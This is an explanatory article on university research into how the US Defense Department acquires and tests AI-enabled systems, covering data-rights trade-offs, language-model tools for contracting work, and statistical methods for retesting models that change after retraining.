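# Acquisition Innovation Research Center (AIRC) studies on how the US Defense Department buys AI-enabled systems

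## What is AIRC, and what has it studied about buying AI?

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (AIRC) is a network of university researchers that studies how the US Defense Department (restyled the Department of War in 2025) buys and maintains its equipment, software and services. Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey leads the network, and faculty and students from more than twenty other universities join for individual projects. Its subjects range from submarine repair docks to contractors that break labor law, and AI accounts for a small share of them. The AI studies start from the problem that much of the Department's buying process assumes a product with a settled design. An AI-enabled system, in which at least one function depends on a trained model, can behave differently after each retraining or when the data it receives no longer resemble the data it was trained on.

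### Origin, leadership and money

AIRC has its origins in a law Congress passed in December 2019, now section 4142 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code and originally section 2361a. The law requires the Secretary of Defense to maintain outside research on acquisition, the Department's term for developing, buying and supporting what it needs. Part of that research must come from an organization inside a civilian university that the federal government neither owns nor operates. The law also calls for pilot programs, data repositories, executive education and a continuing review of whether the government has acted on earlier studies' recommendations. Congress set a deadline of March 2020, and the Department established AIRC that September. A December 2024 amendment abolished the post of director that the original law created and made the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and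 Sustainment responsible for the annual report to Congress.

That Under Secretary's office (the Acquisition and Sustainment office) is AIRC's main sponsor. One of its directorates, Acquisition Enablers, placed the new center inside an existing one, the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), which Stevens has led since 2008. SERC is a university-affiliated research center, so the Department can fund work there without competition in order to maintain an essential research capability. According to AIRC's *Extramural Acquisition Innovation and Research Activities* (2024), the annual report for fiscal 2023, placing AIRC within SERC sped up the launch and gave it a ready-made group of universities. The two centers now present themselves as a single joint center, which makes it easy to mistake SERC's work on AI for AIRC's.

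Dinesh Verma is executive director of both, and Philip Antón is AIRC's chief scientist. The AIRC brochure *Transforming the Defense Workforce Through Policy, Skills, and Culture* lists James Ruocco, then performing the duties of Assistant Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, as principal sponsor, and Nickee Abbott of the Acquisition and Sustainment office as executive sponsor.

AIRC began without its own budget line. The Acquisition Enablers directorate mostly had to compete for money from an account meant for developing the acquisition workforce. By fiscal 2023, about two-thirds of the funding came from outside that directorate, including money Congress appropriated for the Defense Civilian Training Corps, a scholarship program for future civilian staff that AIRC designed and is piloting. The annual report gives no total budget, but it lists 86 projects since AIRC began. Of these, 42 were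 active in fiscal 2023 (18 finished during the year, 9 were continuing and 15 had just begun). Twenty defense organizations had sponsored or championed at least one project. AIRC also reports more than 100 recommendations and concepts from its first two years, but doesn't say how many the Department adopted.

That report, dated January 2024, appears to be the latest public one, although the law requires one every year. AIRC is still active. In its April newsletter, SERC (2026) announced a new AIRC discussion series on defense acquisition, whose first panel was about laboratories for testing policy.

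### How a study runs

Ideas for projects come from Department offices with a problem, from Congress, or from faculty. According to AIRC's *Innovative Approaches to Enduring Challenges*, the sponsor and the researchers need only a short statement of work and a proposal before funding moves through the SERC contract. A professor leads the team, which usually includes people with firsthand experience of defense buying. Some projects begin as "incubators", small exploratory efforts that compete for further support. One incubator round, on making defense systems work together, drew 29 proposals, and AIRC started three.

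AIRC intends its studies to move from research and modeling to a pilot, then to training and "transition", its word for handing a result to the people who will use it. Many stop at the report. The Department must clear each report for open release, which can take months. AIRC's *Research Reports*, the center's publication list, includes a study of agile development that the team completed in October 2022 and released in June 2023. Clearance doesn't mean that the Department endorses a report, and the reports carry a notice that the findings and recommendations are the authors' alone. But the office that pays for a study generally helps to frame its question, so the list of topics reflects what sponsors wanted to know at least as much as what mattered most about AI.

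### The steps of a defense purchase

In *FY2024 NDAA* (2024), the Congressional Research Service describes the defense acquisition system as the process the Department uses to develop and buy goods and services from contractors, from design through testing and deployment to disposal. Five steps in this process matter for AI.

A purchase starts with a requirement, an approved statement of what the military needs a system to do. The Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) was the formal process for approving requirements until the Department moved to abolish it in 2025. A requirement for a truck can specify a payload and a range, but an accuracy figure for a model that recognizes vehicles in images means little unless the requirement also states which vehicles, in what weather and through which sensor. The best available model may also change while the paperwork is being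 processed.

The program then follows an acquisition pathway, one of six sets of rules for different kinds of purchase. The Middle Tier of Acquisition is for quickly prototyping and fielding fairly mature technology, and the Software Acquisition Pathway is for software that developers release in short cycles. An AI-enabled drone combines an airframe that changes slowly with a model that may need retraining every few weeks, so a single pathway may suit only one of them.

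The contract sets the price and the government's data rights, which are its license to use, change and share the technical data and software that the contractor delivers. The government and the contractor often argue over drawings and source code for a conventional machine, and for a trained model the argument extends to the training data and learned parameters. Without that data and those parameters, the government may be unable to retrain the model, inspect it closely or hire another firm to maintain it.

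Test and evaluation comes next, to check whether the system meets its specification and works in realistic use. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees realistic-use testing for weapons. Good results on a set of test cases are weaker evidence for a model than for a mechanical part, because small changes in the input can cause unexpected errors and retraining can invalidate earlier test results. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), a SERC project rather than an AIRC one, lists other hazards for testers, including drifting data, deliberate poisoning of the training data and decisions that are hard to explain.

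Fielding puts the system in the hands of units and begins years of support. During that time, a model can get worse without being changed because the world no longer resembles its training data. Emma Meno of Virginia Tech, who led the same project, and her team therefore want programs to plan how they will detect a decline, find its cause, respond and retest. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), which summarizes the work, says that defense guidance and academic writing have largely not addressed the period between a drop in performance and a re-engineered fix.

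These difficulties also arise outside weapons purchases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed AI purchases at the Defense Department and three civilian agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* describes problems including intellectual property, data ownership, contract requirements, testing, pricing and buyers' lack of technical expertise.

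### Buying AI, and using AI to buy

"AI in acquisition" refers to two different activities. The first is buying a system that contains a model, which requires the Department to decide what to ask for, what rights to pay for and how to test it. The second is the Department's own staff using a model for their office work, whatever they are buying. For example, a chatbot that summarizes contract law can help an official who is buying boots, but it does not show whether a target-recognition model is fit for use.

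AIRC has studied both buying AI and using AI in the buying process. Its main studies on buying AI cover the trade-off between rights to a model and the cost of testing it, and methods for testing AI-enabled systems. Its longest-running project on using AI in the buying process is a training assistant for cost estimators, the analysts who predict what a program will cost. The Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office sponsored the assistant, which was intended for experienced estimators who had to learn about an unfamiliar kind of product, in this case space systems.

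The project shows how quickly language models changed the design of such tools. In the first version, built in 2021–22, a neural network sorted each question into one of a fixed number of types, and the program looked up the facts and put them into an answer template. Each new type of question needed a new template. *Cognitive Assistant for Training Cost Estimators* (Selva, Chaspari and Salado, 2023) describes the replacement, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4. One software agent identifies the information needed to answer a question, and a second retrieves it from the course material and the learner's record. The assistant can then answer in free text and cite the slide it used. The program also estimates each learner's skill in every topic and picks practice questions accordingly.

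A trial followed in 2023–24, with 51 students at Texas A&M University and 22 government cost analysts. *Cognitive Assistant for Training Cost Estimators* (Chaspari, Salado and Selva, 2024) reports that students who used the assistant scored 6 points higher on the test than those who didn't. It adds that the gain probably came at least partly from the extra time the students spent with the material, which another kind of tool might also have produced. Fourteen of the 51 students said they had not used the assistant, and none of the government analysts used it for the module on remote-sensing payloads. The team delivered the software to the sponsor with a plan for putting it into service. Funding for the three stages totaled $354,000.

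The newer projects deal with documents. *Bot Automation Using Large Language Models (LLMs) and Plugins* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool the team built for a contracting center of the Air Force's Air Combat Command. The tool reports the status of entries in the government's database of contractor performance ratings. The team also demonstrated how a language model might extract fields from contracts or help draft new ones, and the sponsor agreed that the demonstrations were promising. Because contract files are sensitive and models make mistakes, the team advised the center to concentrate on open-source models it could run on its own computers.

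Each year Congress passes a defense authorization act hundreds of pages long, and specialists read it line by line for anything that requires a change in the federal purchasing regulation or its defense supplement. They then draft new text for the affected rule, publish it for comment, sort the comments and revise. In a February 2025 prototype, *AI-based DPCAP FAR/DFARS Change Support Tool*, Mayer, Butler and colleagues (2025) automated parts of this work for the Department's pricing and contracting policy office, while a Stevens team worked on finding the relevant passages. The user of the Virginia Tech tool names a section of the act and a section of the defense supplement, and GPT-4o drafts the amended rule and the accompanying notice. After the public comments, the tool removes duplicates, sorts the remaining comments into at most six groups, summarizes each group and suggests edits.

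Mayer and colleagues report that language models invent section numbers, so drafts often contain placeholders and a specialist has to edit the result. The prototype can amend an existing rule but cannot write one from scratch, and the full text of a proposed rule was often too long for the model. When the team tested the tool on a change that was already final, the model was likely to draw on the finished rule it was supposed to produce. The team also tested it on unfinished rules, but the published evidence consists of worked examples, with no error rates or measure of the hours saved. This evidence supports a closer trial by the specialists, which the team recommended.

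SERC (2026) featured two more language-processing projects in its June newsletter. One is a web platform from Stevens that automates the analysis of acquisition policy documents. The other is a joint Stevens and Virginia Tech effort to recognize and categorize acquisition documents.

### The studies at a glance

No public record shows that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Department's central office for data and AI, sponsored any of the studies below, although it would be an obvious sponsor for research on buying AI. The CDAO does not appear in the project tables of AIRC's fiscal 2023 report, and the title pages of the later reports on AI tools list other offices.

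Several of the studies are about defense buying in general and apply to AI only by extension. For example, *Innovative, Data-Enabled Acquisition Strategy (IDEAS)* (Anton, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) is about managing and using acquisition data. The table gives completion dates where AIRC provides them and publication dates otherwise. "Not listed" means that AIRC names no sponsor for the study in its public lists.

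| Study | Date | Universities | Sponsor | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI-enabled systems (perspective paper) | Sept 2022 | Virginia Tech | Not listed | Buying AI |
| Model rights and testing costs | Dec 2022 | Virginia Tech, Purdue | Not listed | Buying AI |
| Methods for testing cyber, security and AI | Sept 2023 | Virginia Tech | Operational test office | Buying AI, in part |
| Digital engineering in testing | Sept 2023 | Virginia Tech | Operational test office | General |
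| Improving JCIDS, second study | Sept 2023 | Stevens | Special Operations Command; Acquisition and Sustainment office | General |
| Agile acquisition | Oct 2022 | Stevens | Not listed | General |
| Data-enabled acquisition strategy | Dec 2022, amended Aug 2024 | Stevens, Virginia Tech | Acquisition and Sustainment office | General |
| Training assistant for cost estimators | 2021–24 | Texas A&M, Arizona | Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation | Using AI to buy |
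| Contracting bots | July 2024 | Virginia Tech | Air Combat Command | Using AI to buy |
| Rule-change tool | Feb 2025 | Virginia Tech | Pricing and contracting policy office | Using AI to buy |

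## How much access to a contractor's AI model should the government buy?

A contractor can deliver an AI-enabled system as a sealed product, or it can also hand over the trained model, the training data and the retraining tools. The government pays more for each addition because the contractor is giving up material its competitors would like to have. But the added access may save money, since testers who can look inside a system might need fewer trials before they trust it.

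AIRC studied this trade-off most directly in an incubator project that Peter Beling and Laura Freeman of Virginia Tech ran with Jitesh Panchal of Purdue. In the abstract of their *Incubator Report* (2022), they hypothesized that programs could cut their costs significantly by balancing the price of rights to data and algorithms against the cost of testing.

### Why access might reduce testing

Testers usually treat a system as a black box, feeding it sample inputs and comparing the outputs with what they expected. In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, a follow-up from the same team, Freeman and Wach (2023) hypothesize that testers would need fewer samples if they had the model itself, fewer still if they also had the algorithms and training data, and the fewest if they also had the contractor's engineering models of the whole system.

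Suppose the training images for a vehicle detector include almost no snow. A tester who knows this can concentrate the trials on winter scenes instead of sampling every kind of weather to find the weakness. But testers can predict little about how a model will behave somewhere new by inspecting its learned parameters, so the government needs some field trials however much access it buys. Each increase in access therefore probably saves less testing than the one before, while the price may rise steeply once the government asks for the contractor's most valuable material.

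The following figures are an illustration and do not come from AIRC.

| Access | Rights ($ million) | Testing ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Partial | 5 | 22 | 27 |
| Full | 20 | 15 | 35 |

Partial access has the lowest total cost here. It costs $5 million and reduces testing costs by $18 million. Moving from partial to full access costs another $15 million but saves only $7 million more on testing.

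Different assumptions would change which option is cheapest. Full access becomes cheapest if the contractor will sell it for less than $12 million, or if partial access costs more than $13 million. Buying no access becomes cheapest if access barely reduces testing costs, perhaps because testers lack the skills to use it or because a compulsory field trial accounts for most of those costs. If either level of access cut testing costs by only $4 million, the totals would be $40 million with no access, $41 million with partial access and $56 million with full access.

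Retraining matters most for AI. Suppose one payment for rights covers every later version of the model, but the government must repeat the full round of testing after each major update. After two rounds, partial access costs $49 million in total and full access costs $50 million. After three, the totals are $71 million and $65 million, and full access remains less expensive with every further round. The table also leaves out the value of being able to hire another firm to maintain the model. If that saved more than $8 million over the system's life, full access would cost less even with a single round of testing.

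### What the researchers built

For its experiments, the team chose the surveillance drone from Silverfish, an imaginary weapon that guards a field with networked munitions. The drone has to spot an approaching attacker and report the attacker's position. For the drone's vision, the researchers used YOLO, an openly available program that finds objects in images, and tested it on soccer footage and street traffic in place of the real mission. The two soccer teams represented friends and enemies. In the traffic footage, which the researchers filmed with a cheap drone and a better one, small vehicles represented friends and large ones enemies.

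Freeman and Wach sort what a tester can know about an AI-enabled system into four layers of an "onion". From the outside in, the layers are the mission, the system's functional design, the model's behavior, and the physical implementation. They aimed to connect each layer of knowledge to the amount of testing still needed.

The calculation starts from the four possible outcomes of a detection: a correct alarm, a miss, a false alarm and a correct silence. Each has a cost C and a probability P, and the expected cost of relying on the system is C₁P₁ + C₂P₂ + C₃P₃ + C₄P₄. A miss may cost far more than a false alarm. Testers begin with an estimate of how often the system succeeds and revise it after every trial. In the paper's example, an initial guess of 40% moves toward the true rate of 70%.

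The initial guess is weighted as if the tester had already run a certain number of trials. Access to a contractor's own test records might therefore save money by justifying a heavier starting weight and so fewer new trials. Freeman and Wach do not make this argument. They leave the experiment that would test the hypothesis to future work. It would vary what testers know and find the least testing that would be adequate each time. They call their work "building blocks" for a later study of costs and benefits.

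The pilots could not have shown how much access the government should buy. The team trained its own detector for the soccer footage but used a ready-made one for the traffic, so its access differed between the two. The tasks differed too, so comparing the results would not isolate the effect of access. YOLO was also free to use, so nobody had to negotiate a price for it.

*Bayesian-methods for Test & Evaluation of Learning-Based Systems*, a set of Acquisition Innovation Research Center project slides from September 2022, lists the trade-off between rights and testing both as the project's value to the government and as a next step. Wach, Krometis and colleagues (2022), in *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation*, then also left the trade-off for later research. They described their data set as small and planned to add measures such as cost to the method,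 then simulate policy changes.

Two years later, the questions were still open. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024) ask in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* how much access the government needs and how much it should pay. Their slides report a 41% cut in testing costs, but the savings came from a better way of choosing which simulations to run, not from buying rights.

The most practical suggestion comes from Seif, Sonanis and colleagues in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a journal article from work that the operational test office funded. They write that developers produce a great deal of test evidence, but that the Department usually can't get it because it is proprietary. They propose that developers share summaries of it. Their example is a heat map of a detector's errors, which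 shows that most of the missed or misplaced objects lie near the edges of the picture. A tester could use that map to plan trials without seeing any training images, and a contractor would presumably charge less for it than for the data.

The article also gives a reason to doubt that full access is worth its price. The ready-made detector was trained on a public collection of more than 200,000 labeled images, and the researchers did not have time to look at them all. A program office that bought a contractor's training data could easily lack the time to review it all, too.

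### Standard licenses and trained models

A program office buys access through a license. Under defense purchasing rules, the government's rights generally depend on who paid for development, as GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains. The table gives the main categories in simplified form.

| License | Usual basis | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Government paid for development | Use, change and share the material for any purpose |
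| Government purpose | Government and contractor both paid | Use it and share it with other firms for government work, but not for commercial use; normally becomes unlimited after five years |
| Limited (technical data) | Contractor paid | Use it inside the government, with few exceptions for sharing |
| Restricted (software) | Contractor paid | Run and copy it within tight limits |
| Commercial | Software on sale to the public | Whatever the seller's ordinary license allows, if that is lawful and meets the need |

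The two sides can also negotiate a special license, although the Department may not accept less than limited rights in technical data.

These categories suit drawings, manuals and conventional software better than trained models. On a truck, lawyers can separate a privately funded engine from a gun mount that the government paid for. But if a firm builds a general vision model at its own expense and the Air Force then pays to adapt it to aerial photographs, the adaptation often changes parameters throughout the model, in which case no part of the file clearly belongs to either funder.

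A model's parameters, or weights, are hard to classify as either technical data or software, because no programmer wrote them, yet the system cannot work without them. Training data is a kind of database, and the defense rules exclude databases from their definition of software. Some of the training data may belong to third parties, in which case the contractor can't license it.

A retraining pipeline is harder still to classify, because it combines code, rented computing, labeling instructions and the know-how of particular staff. By law the Department has unlimited rights in the technical data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except detailed manufacturing or process data. Retraining instructions could arguably be either maintenance instructions or process data. This distinction already causes problems for ordinary equipment, and GAO suggested that Congress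 consider clarifying how it applies to process data needed for maintenance.

The contract also has to require delivery of what the government licenses. A license to modify a model is useless if the contractor never has to hand over the file, and a firm that runs its model on its own servers may not deliver a copy. The JAG Reporter's *Acquiring Machine-Readable Data*, from the Air Force's legal corps, warns that a machine-learning model will fail to meet its objectives without properly formatted and conditioned data. A contract for training data therefore has to specify the file formats and labels as well as the license.

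### AIRC's general work on intellectual property

AIRC's other studies in this area cover defense buying in general rather than AI. They are relevant because a program office cannot weigh rights against testing unless it knows what the rights cost and has people who can negotiate for them.

In 2021 the Acquisition and Sustainment office and its research and engineering counterpart sponsored an attempt to gather that knowledge in a repository of model contract language and good examples of intellectual property terms. *IP Data Repository Study* (Freeman and Mayer, 2021) describes a tool that collected public records of 15.4 million contract actions from fiscal 2018 to early 2021, covering $1.797 trillion in spending. The government website limited each report to 150,000 records, so the team automated a browser to search in short date ranges.

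Those records show who bought what from whom, but not the license terms, which are in the contract documents. The Department keeps those documents in a separate system that requires a government access card, and the researchers' contract did not authorize cards for them, so they couldn't analyze the clauses they had set out to collect. They told their sponsors that access problems were obstructing any repository of such clauses. The study produced a working search tool but no evidence about the price or effect of data rights.

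The Department has long had difficulty pricing intellectual property. GAO reported in 2021 that it lacked expertise in valuing it. Congress has also authorized a pilot program to test valuation methods, including commercial ones, on defense programs, and the Department has sent Congress its fourth and final annual report on the pilot. The figures in the first column of the illustration are guesses unless the Department has a credible price for each level of access.

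A Georgetown University team led by Claudia Stewart completed a study in October 2021 that sought a "lean" approach, in which a program buys only the deliverables and license rights it needs, when it needs them, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's summary. The summary does not mention models, but a program could apply this approach to an AI-enabled system by negotiating a fixed-price option on full access to the model while firms are still competing for the contract. The government would then use the option only if the model turned out to need frequent retraining.

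In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, Congress called for recommendations on teaching acquisition staff about startup finance and operations, including new ways to negotiate data rights for software. Ramirez-Marquez (2023) responded with a proposed set of course modules in *Curricula for Startup Business Operations, Financing, and Intellectual Property*. The modules mention AI in only one line, alongside blockchain. He searched the web for existing material and found more than 210 courses, but little that dealt directly with software rights, and he concluded that the subject needed a new course.

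The report states that it relies on online descriptions of courses and books, without interviews with experts, and does not assess how much any group of staff needs to know. AIRC asked the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Department's buyers, to review the modules and decide whether it wanted more help from the center in fiscal 2025.

In 2024 and 2025, George Mason University's Baroni Center for Government Contracting mapped license rights for AIRC. Its three reports for AIRC cover acquisition, intellectual property and the defense industrial base.

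### Flexible agreements and vendor lock-in

All this assumes that a capable firm will sell to the Department. Andrew Bowne, a military lawyer who has advised the Air Force's AI program at MIT, argues that the standard rules deter such firms. Private companies develop most AI with their own money for civilian customers, so they have less reason than a traditional weapons maker to accept unfamiliar terms. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Bowne surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them. The firms preferred contracts that were quick, negotiable and open to revision as the work proceeded.

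Bowne recommends wider use of "other transactions", agreements that Congress lets the Department make outside most standard purchasing rules. He and Benjamin McMartin of George Mason also wrote a white paper on custom data licenses for AI projects. The director of the center where McMartin was a fellow called the paper "an excellent framework" (ExecutiveGov, 2022). AIRC does not list the white paper among its own research reports.

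The firms Bowne studied found the Department an attractive customer despite its contracting practices, so his evidence falls short of showing that the rules keep AI firms away. A survey of sellers is also a poor guide to what the Department should accept, since firms naturally prefer to keep control of their models.

The main objection to accepting less access is vendor lock-in, in which the government depends on one supplier because it lacks the rights or data to use another. GAO examined five weapon systems already in service, including the F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine, and found lock-in caused by gaps in data rights. Officials said it could raise costs and lengthen repairs, and that little could be done once a system was in service. GAO picked programs with known data-rights problems, so its sample doesn't show how common lock-in is. The audit wasn't about AI, but a model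 that needs regular retraining would expose the government to the same dependence at every update.

GAO's report also gives Bowne some support. Officials told GAO that programs unsure of their future needs sometimes ask for more rights than they will use, which can raise the price or lead contractors not to bid. In the illustration, a firm's refusal to bid has the same effect as a price for full access that the government can't pay.

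The choice between standard and flexible contracts may therefore matter less than it seems. A negotiated license can give the government more or fewer rights than the standard categories do. A program could let a firm keep its general-purpose model but insist on getting what it would need to change suppliers, such as the mission data, labels and test records. That depends on officials knowing what they need before they sign, and recent audits suggest that many don't.

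In August 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* examined how well the Air Force was writing such needs into its contracts. MeriTalk reports that one program office had defined and documented its requirements, while three others could not show how they had validated theirs. A 2019 Department instruction requires programs to prepare an intellectual property strategy, but GAO found in September 2025 that none of the strategies it reviewed contained every required element. The F-35 program released its strategy in July 2025, eleven years after GAO recommended one.

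GAO also found that the Department's guidance focuses on programs early in development and offers much less to those already in service. In September 2025, the Department agreed to provide more planning information for fielded systems and to assess the software tools that help staff check what contractors deliver. That help would be especially useful for AI, because program staff may not learn how often a model needs retraining until the system is in use, and how much access is worth buying depends on that.

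## How should AI systems that keep changing be tested?

The Defense Department has traditionally tested weapons in separate phases. The contractor tests its own product, developmental testers check it against the specification, and operational testers then have troops use it under realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes this division in the Air Force. Results from one phase are useful in the next only if the system has changed little.

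Design changes can make old test results unusable even when no AI is involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *test and evaluation* page reported in February 2025 that Boeing had flown hundreds of test hours in prototypes of the T-7A training jet. The Pentagon's top test official said evaluators could not use those hours to judge the aircraft's effectiveness or suitability because the design had changed so much. A program that retrains a model every few months faces the same problem with each update.

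### Why one round of testing is not enough

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why more thorough testing at the start cannot solve the problem. A model's outputs are hard to predict and depend in complex ways on the training data, so testers struggle to generalize from the cases they have tried. Developers also tend to change these systems quickly.

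The hardware around an AI model can also affect how well it performs. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) describes a simulated detection system with a lens, a camera and an image-recognition model. The researchers damaged pixels, dimmed the picture to imitate wear, and doubled or halved the camera's resolution. These changes altered the model's performance, so replacing a camera may be a reason to retest the software that uses its images.

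*Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) lists four further obstacles. Training involves random steps, so repeating it may produce a different model. Testers often lack a reliable way to know the right answer for a given input, which software engineers call the oracle problem. The system's behavior may change during the test. And testers have no agreed standard for how much testing is enough.

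### Two years of work for the operational test office

In a September 2022 paper for the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *AIRC Perspectives* series, Laura Freeman and four Virginia Tech colleagues argued that AI exposes difficulties in traditional testing practice. They wrote that as AI-enabled systems make more decisions, the Department needs test processes that still give it a basis for ensuring effectiveness (whether a system accomplishes its mission), suitability (whether units can operate and maintain it) and survivability (whether it can withstand attack).

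That same month, AIRC began work for the operational test office under two contracts, one on the Middle Tier of Acquisition and the other on digital methods. The researchers and the office soon merged the two efforts. Ten research organizations took part in the first year. Much of the work covered defense testing in general, including joint operations, data security and the reliability of simulations.

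*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) describes three main products of its work on AI. The first is a framework for assessing risk across a system's life, including its training process and the support it needs in the field. The second is an ontology, a structured list of the questions testers should ask at each stage from planning to retirement. The third is a survey of more than 200 academic papers on test methods.

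The survey found that academic research concentrates on what the Department would call developmental testing. It gives much less attention to what happens after a model leaves the laboratory, when operational testers do most of their work. The team therefore advised the operational test office to fund research on that gap. It also recommended using the three products as input to the next round of policy and building a testbed where staff could try out and learn the methods.

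The survey was also written up as a separate report, *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023), which divides a system's life into work on the model itself, integration and deployment, and the period after deployment. In slides for a November 2023 research review, SERC (2023) listed the best practices "so far" for testing AI-enabled systems, starting with the need for new measures.

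According to the second-year report, engineers often compress a model or convert it to another format to fit it onto a small computer in the field. This can slow the model's responses or make it use more computing power without causing an outright failure, and traditional tests may miss the problem. After deployment, new versions of the underlying software libraries can introduce bugs. Freeman and Kerr recommend regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work, whenever engineers rework a fielded system.

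Seven organizations contributed to the second year's work, which produced 71 publications, presentations, tools and other items. One was a digital test plan that links tests to requirements, schedules and results, and can flag conflicts between them. The team also built a mock weapons program around a Lego robot that had to cross a minefield. In a practice design review with officials from the operational test office, they showed how a problem found in testing could change the robot's design and later tests.

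The September 2024 report says the initial contract had ended. It proposes follow-on research and a plan for joint testing early in fiscal 2025, but mentions no contract for a third year.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

In November 2024 slides, SERC (2024) said that the Department's testers did not systematically collect results from all phases of testing and analyze them together. The consequences included redundant tests and gaps in knowledge.

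Retesting an AI system from scratch after each update can take many trials. Suppose, in an example that does not come from AIRC, that a program must demonstrate with 95% confidence that a detector succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the detector's true success rate were exactly 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. The detector must therefore pass 299 trials without a failure. Four model updates a year would take 4 × 299 = 1,196 trials if no evidence carried over.

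Testing may take more than 299 trials. A detector that succeeds 99.9% of the time still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, and a test plan that allows one failure needs 473. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so 299 frames from one video would not satisfy the requirement.

Bayesian statistics, which Freeman and Wach used to revise an estimate after each trial, also offers a way to reuse earlier results. The version in the AIRC reports works as follows:

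1. The team writes its starting estimate, or prior, as a range of possible values with a probability for each. The prior can come from expert judgment or from similar systems.
2. The team updates those probabilities with its test results to get the posterior.
3. When the system or its surroundings change, the team decides how far the old results still apply and reduces their weight accordingly.
4. The reduced-weight posterior becomes the prior for the next round of tests.

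In a simple pass-or-fail case, a weight of 50% means that 299 earlier successes count as 149.5, so the new version needs only 150 trials of its own. The table continues this example, assuming that the original version passed its 299 trials, that every update also passes all of its trials, and that the testers began with no other evidence.

| Weight given to earlier results | New trials per update | New trials for four updates | Chance that an update with 98% reliability passes |
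|---|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 1,196 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 240 | 960 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 150 | 600 | 4.8% |
| 75% | 75 | 300 | 22% |

The last column shows the risk that an update whose reliability has slipped to 98% will still pass. It would almost never pass 299 new trials, but it would pass 75 about one time in five. A larger weight reduces the amount of new testing needed, but it also makes a less reliable update more likely to pass.

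The first-year Middle Tier report compares three ways of combining results from different test phases. With fixed weights, testers choose how much to discount earlier results. A "normalized power prior" estimates the discount from the data, which requires fewer assumptions but much more computing. A hierarchical model analyzes all the phases together and can include assumptions such as lower reliability in operational testing, but testers must refit the whole model whenever new data arrives.

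A short test of a new version contains little information about how closely that version resembles the old one, so testers who estimated the discount from the data would still be relying on their starting assumptions.

The researchers tried these methods on published test data from the Stryker, a family of armored vehicles. They found that combining data from developmental and operational testing was useful but required careful, defensible assumptions. The Stryker study is not evidence about AI. Engineers can often tell which parts of a vehicle a design change affects, while retraining can alter a model's response to almost any input.

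### Deciding which old evidence still applies

A tester deciding how much to discount earlier test results needs to know which changes matter. AIRC's second-year report describes an experiment, called systematic inclusion and exclusion, that could help. Researchers train a series of otherwise similar models, leaving one condition out of each model's training data. They then test each model on images with and without that condition and compare the results statistically.

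The team trained 31 detectors on RarePlanes, a public collection of aircraft images. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day each significantly affected all three performance measures. Season affected only recall, the share of aircraft that the model found. A randomly assigned label, included as a check, had no significant effect.

If the same pattern held for a military detector, moving it from desert to forest would be a better reason to discount old results than moving it from spring to summer. But the method requires training many models, so testers need the training data and the means to retrain. Studying combinations of many conditions also requires an unmanageable number of models.

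The experiment runs in CODEX, a software tool that shows which combinations of conditions appear in a set of training or test data. For example, a tester can find that the training images include snow and darkness but never both in the same image. Performance varied more on combinations missing from the training data, which supports the researchers' suspicion that models behave erratically outside the conditions they were trained on.

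Simulations can also supply evidence for later tests, but a cheap simulation may represent the real system poorly. In a Purdue-led method for balancing cost against accuracy, testers first list the requirements and possible failures, then describe the available simulations. They estimate each simulation's cost and how likely its result is to match real performance. An algorithm then picks the next test by comparing the expected reduction in uncertainty with the cost.

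The researchers demonstrated the method on a self-driving car's vision system, using simulated roads. The method needed 17 tests to reach the target level of certainty, compared with 10 when they used only the most realistic simulation. But most of the 17 required little computing, so the total was 1.61 units of computing instead of 4.34. Choosing tests at random took 3.07 units. The savings in a real test program could be quite different, because these figures measure only computing and the team did not compare the results with trials of a physical car. Freeman and Kerr recommend trying the method next in a realistic acquisition scenario.

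### Testing when time is short

Programs on the Middle Tier pathway aim to produce a working prototype or field a system within five years. AIRC's companion reports name the pathway in their titles, but most of their methods would suit any defense program. The first-year team even designed its framework for combining simulations around JCIDS, a requirements process from which Middle Tier programs were largely exempt.

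Of the methods in these reports, analyzing results while a test is running saves time most directly, because testers can stop once the evidence shows with enough confidence that the system has met or missed its requirement. The team calculated how many miles of driving this approach could have saved for each type of Stryker vehicle, but only after the real tests were over. For an AI-enabled system, stopping early also means testing it in fewer kinds of conditions, so testers would need to cover the important ones first.

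Program managers must also understand the results quickly. In a small pilot, researchers showed people without AI expertise one of two kinds of chart describing image-recognition models with known faults. Participants who saw a "mistake structure matrix", which shows the kinds of errors a model makes, chose the correct model more often, even though both groups had the same performance figures and said they had relied on them. The researchers were still recruiting for the full experiment when they reported this result.

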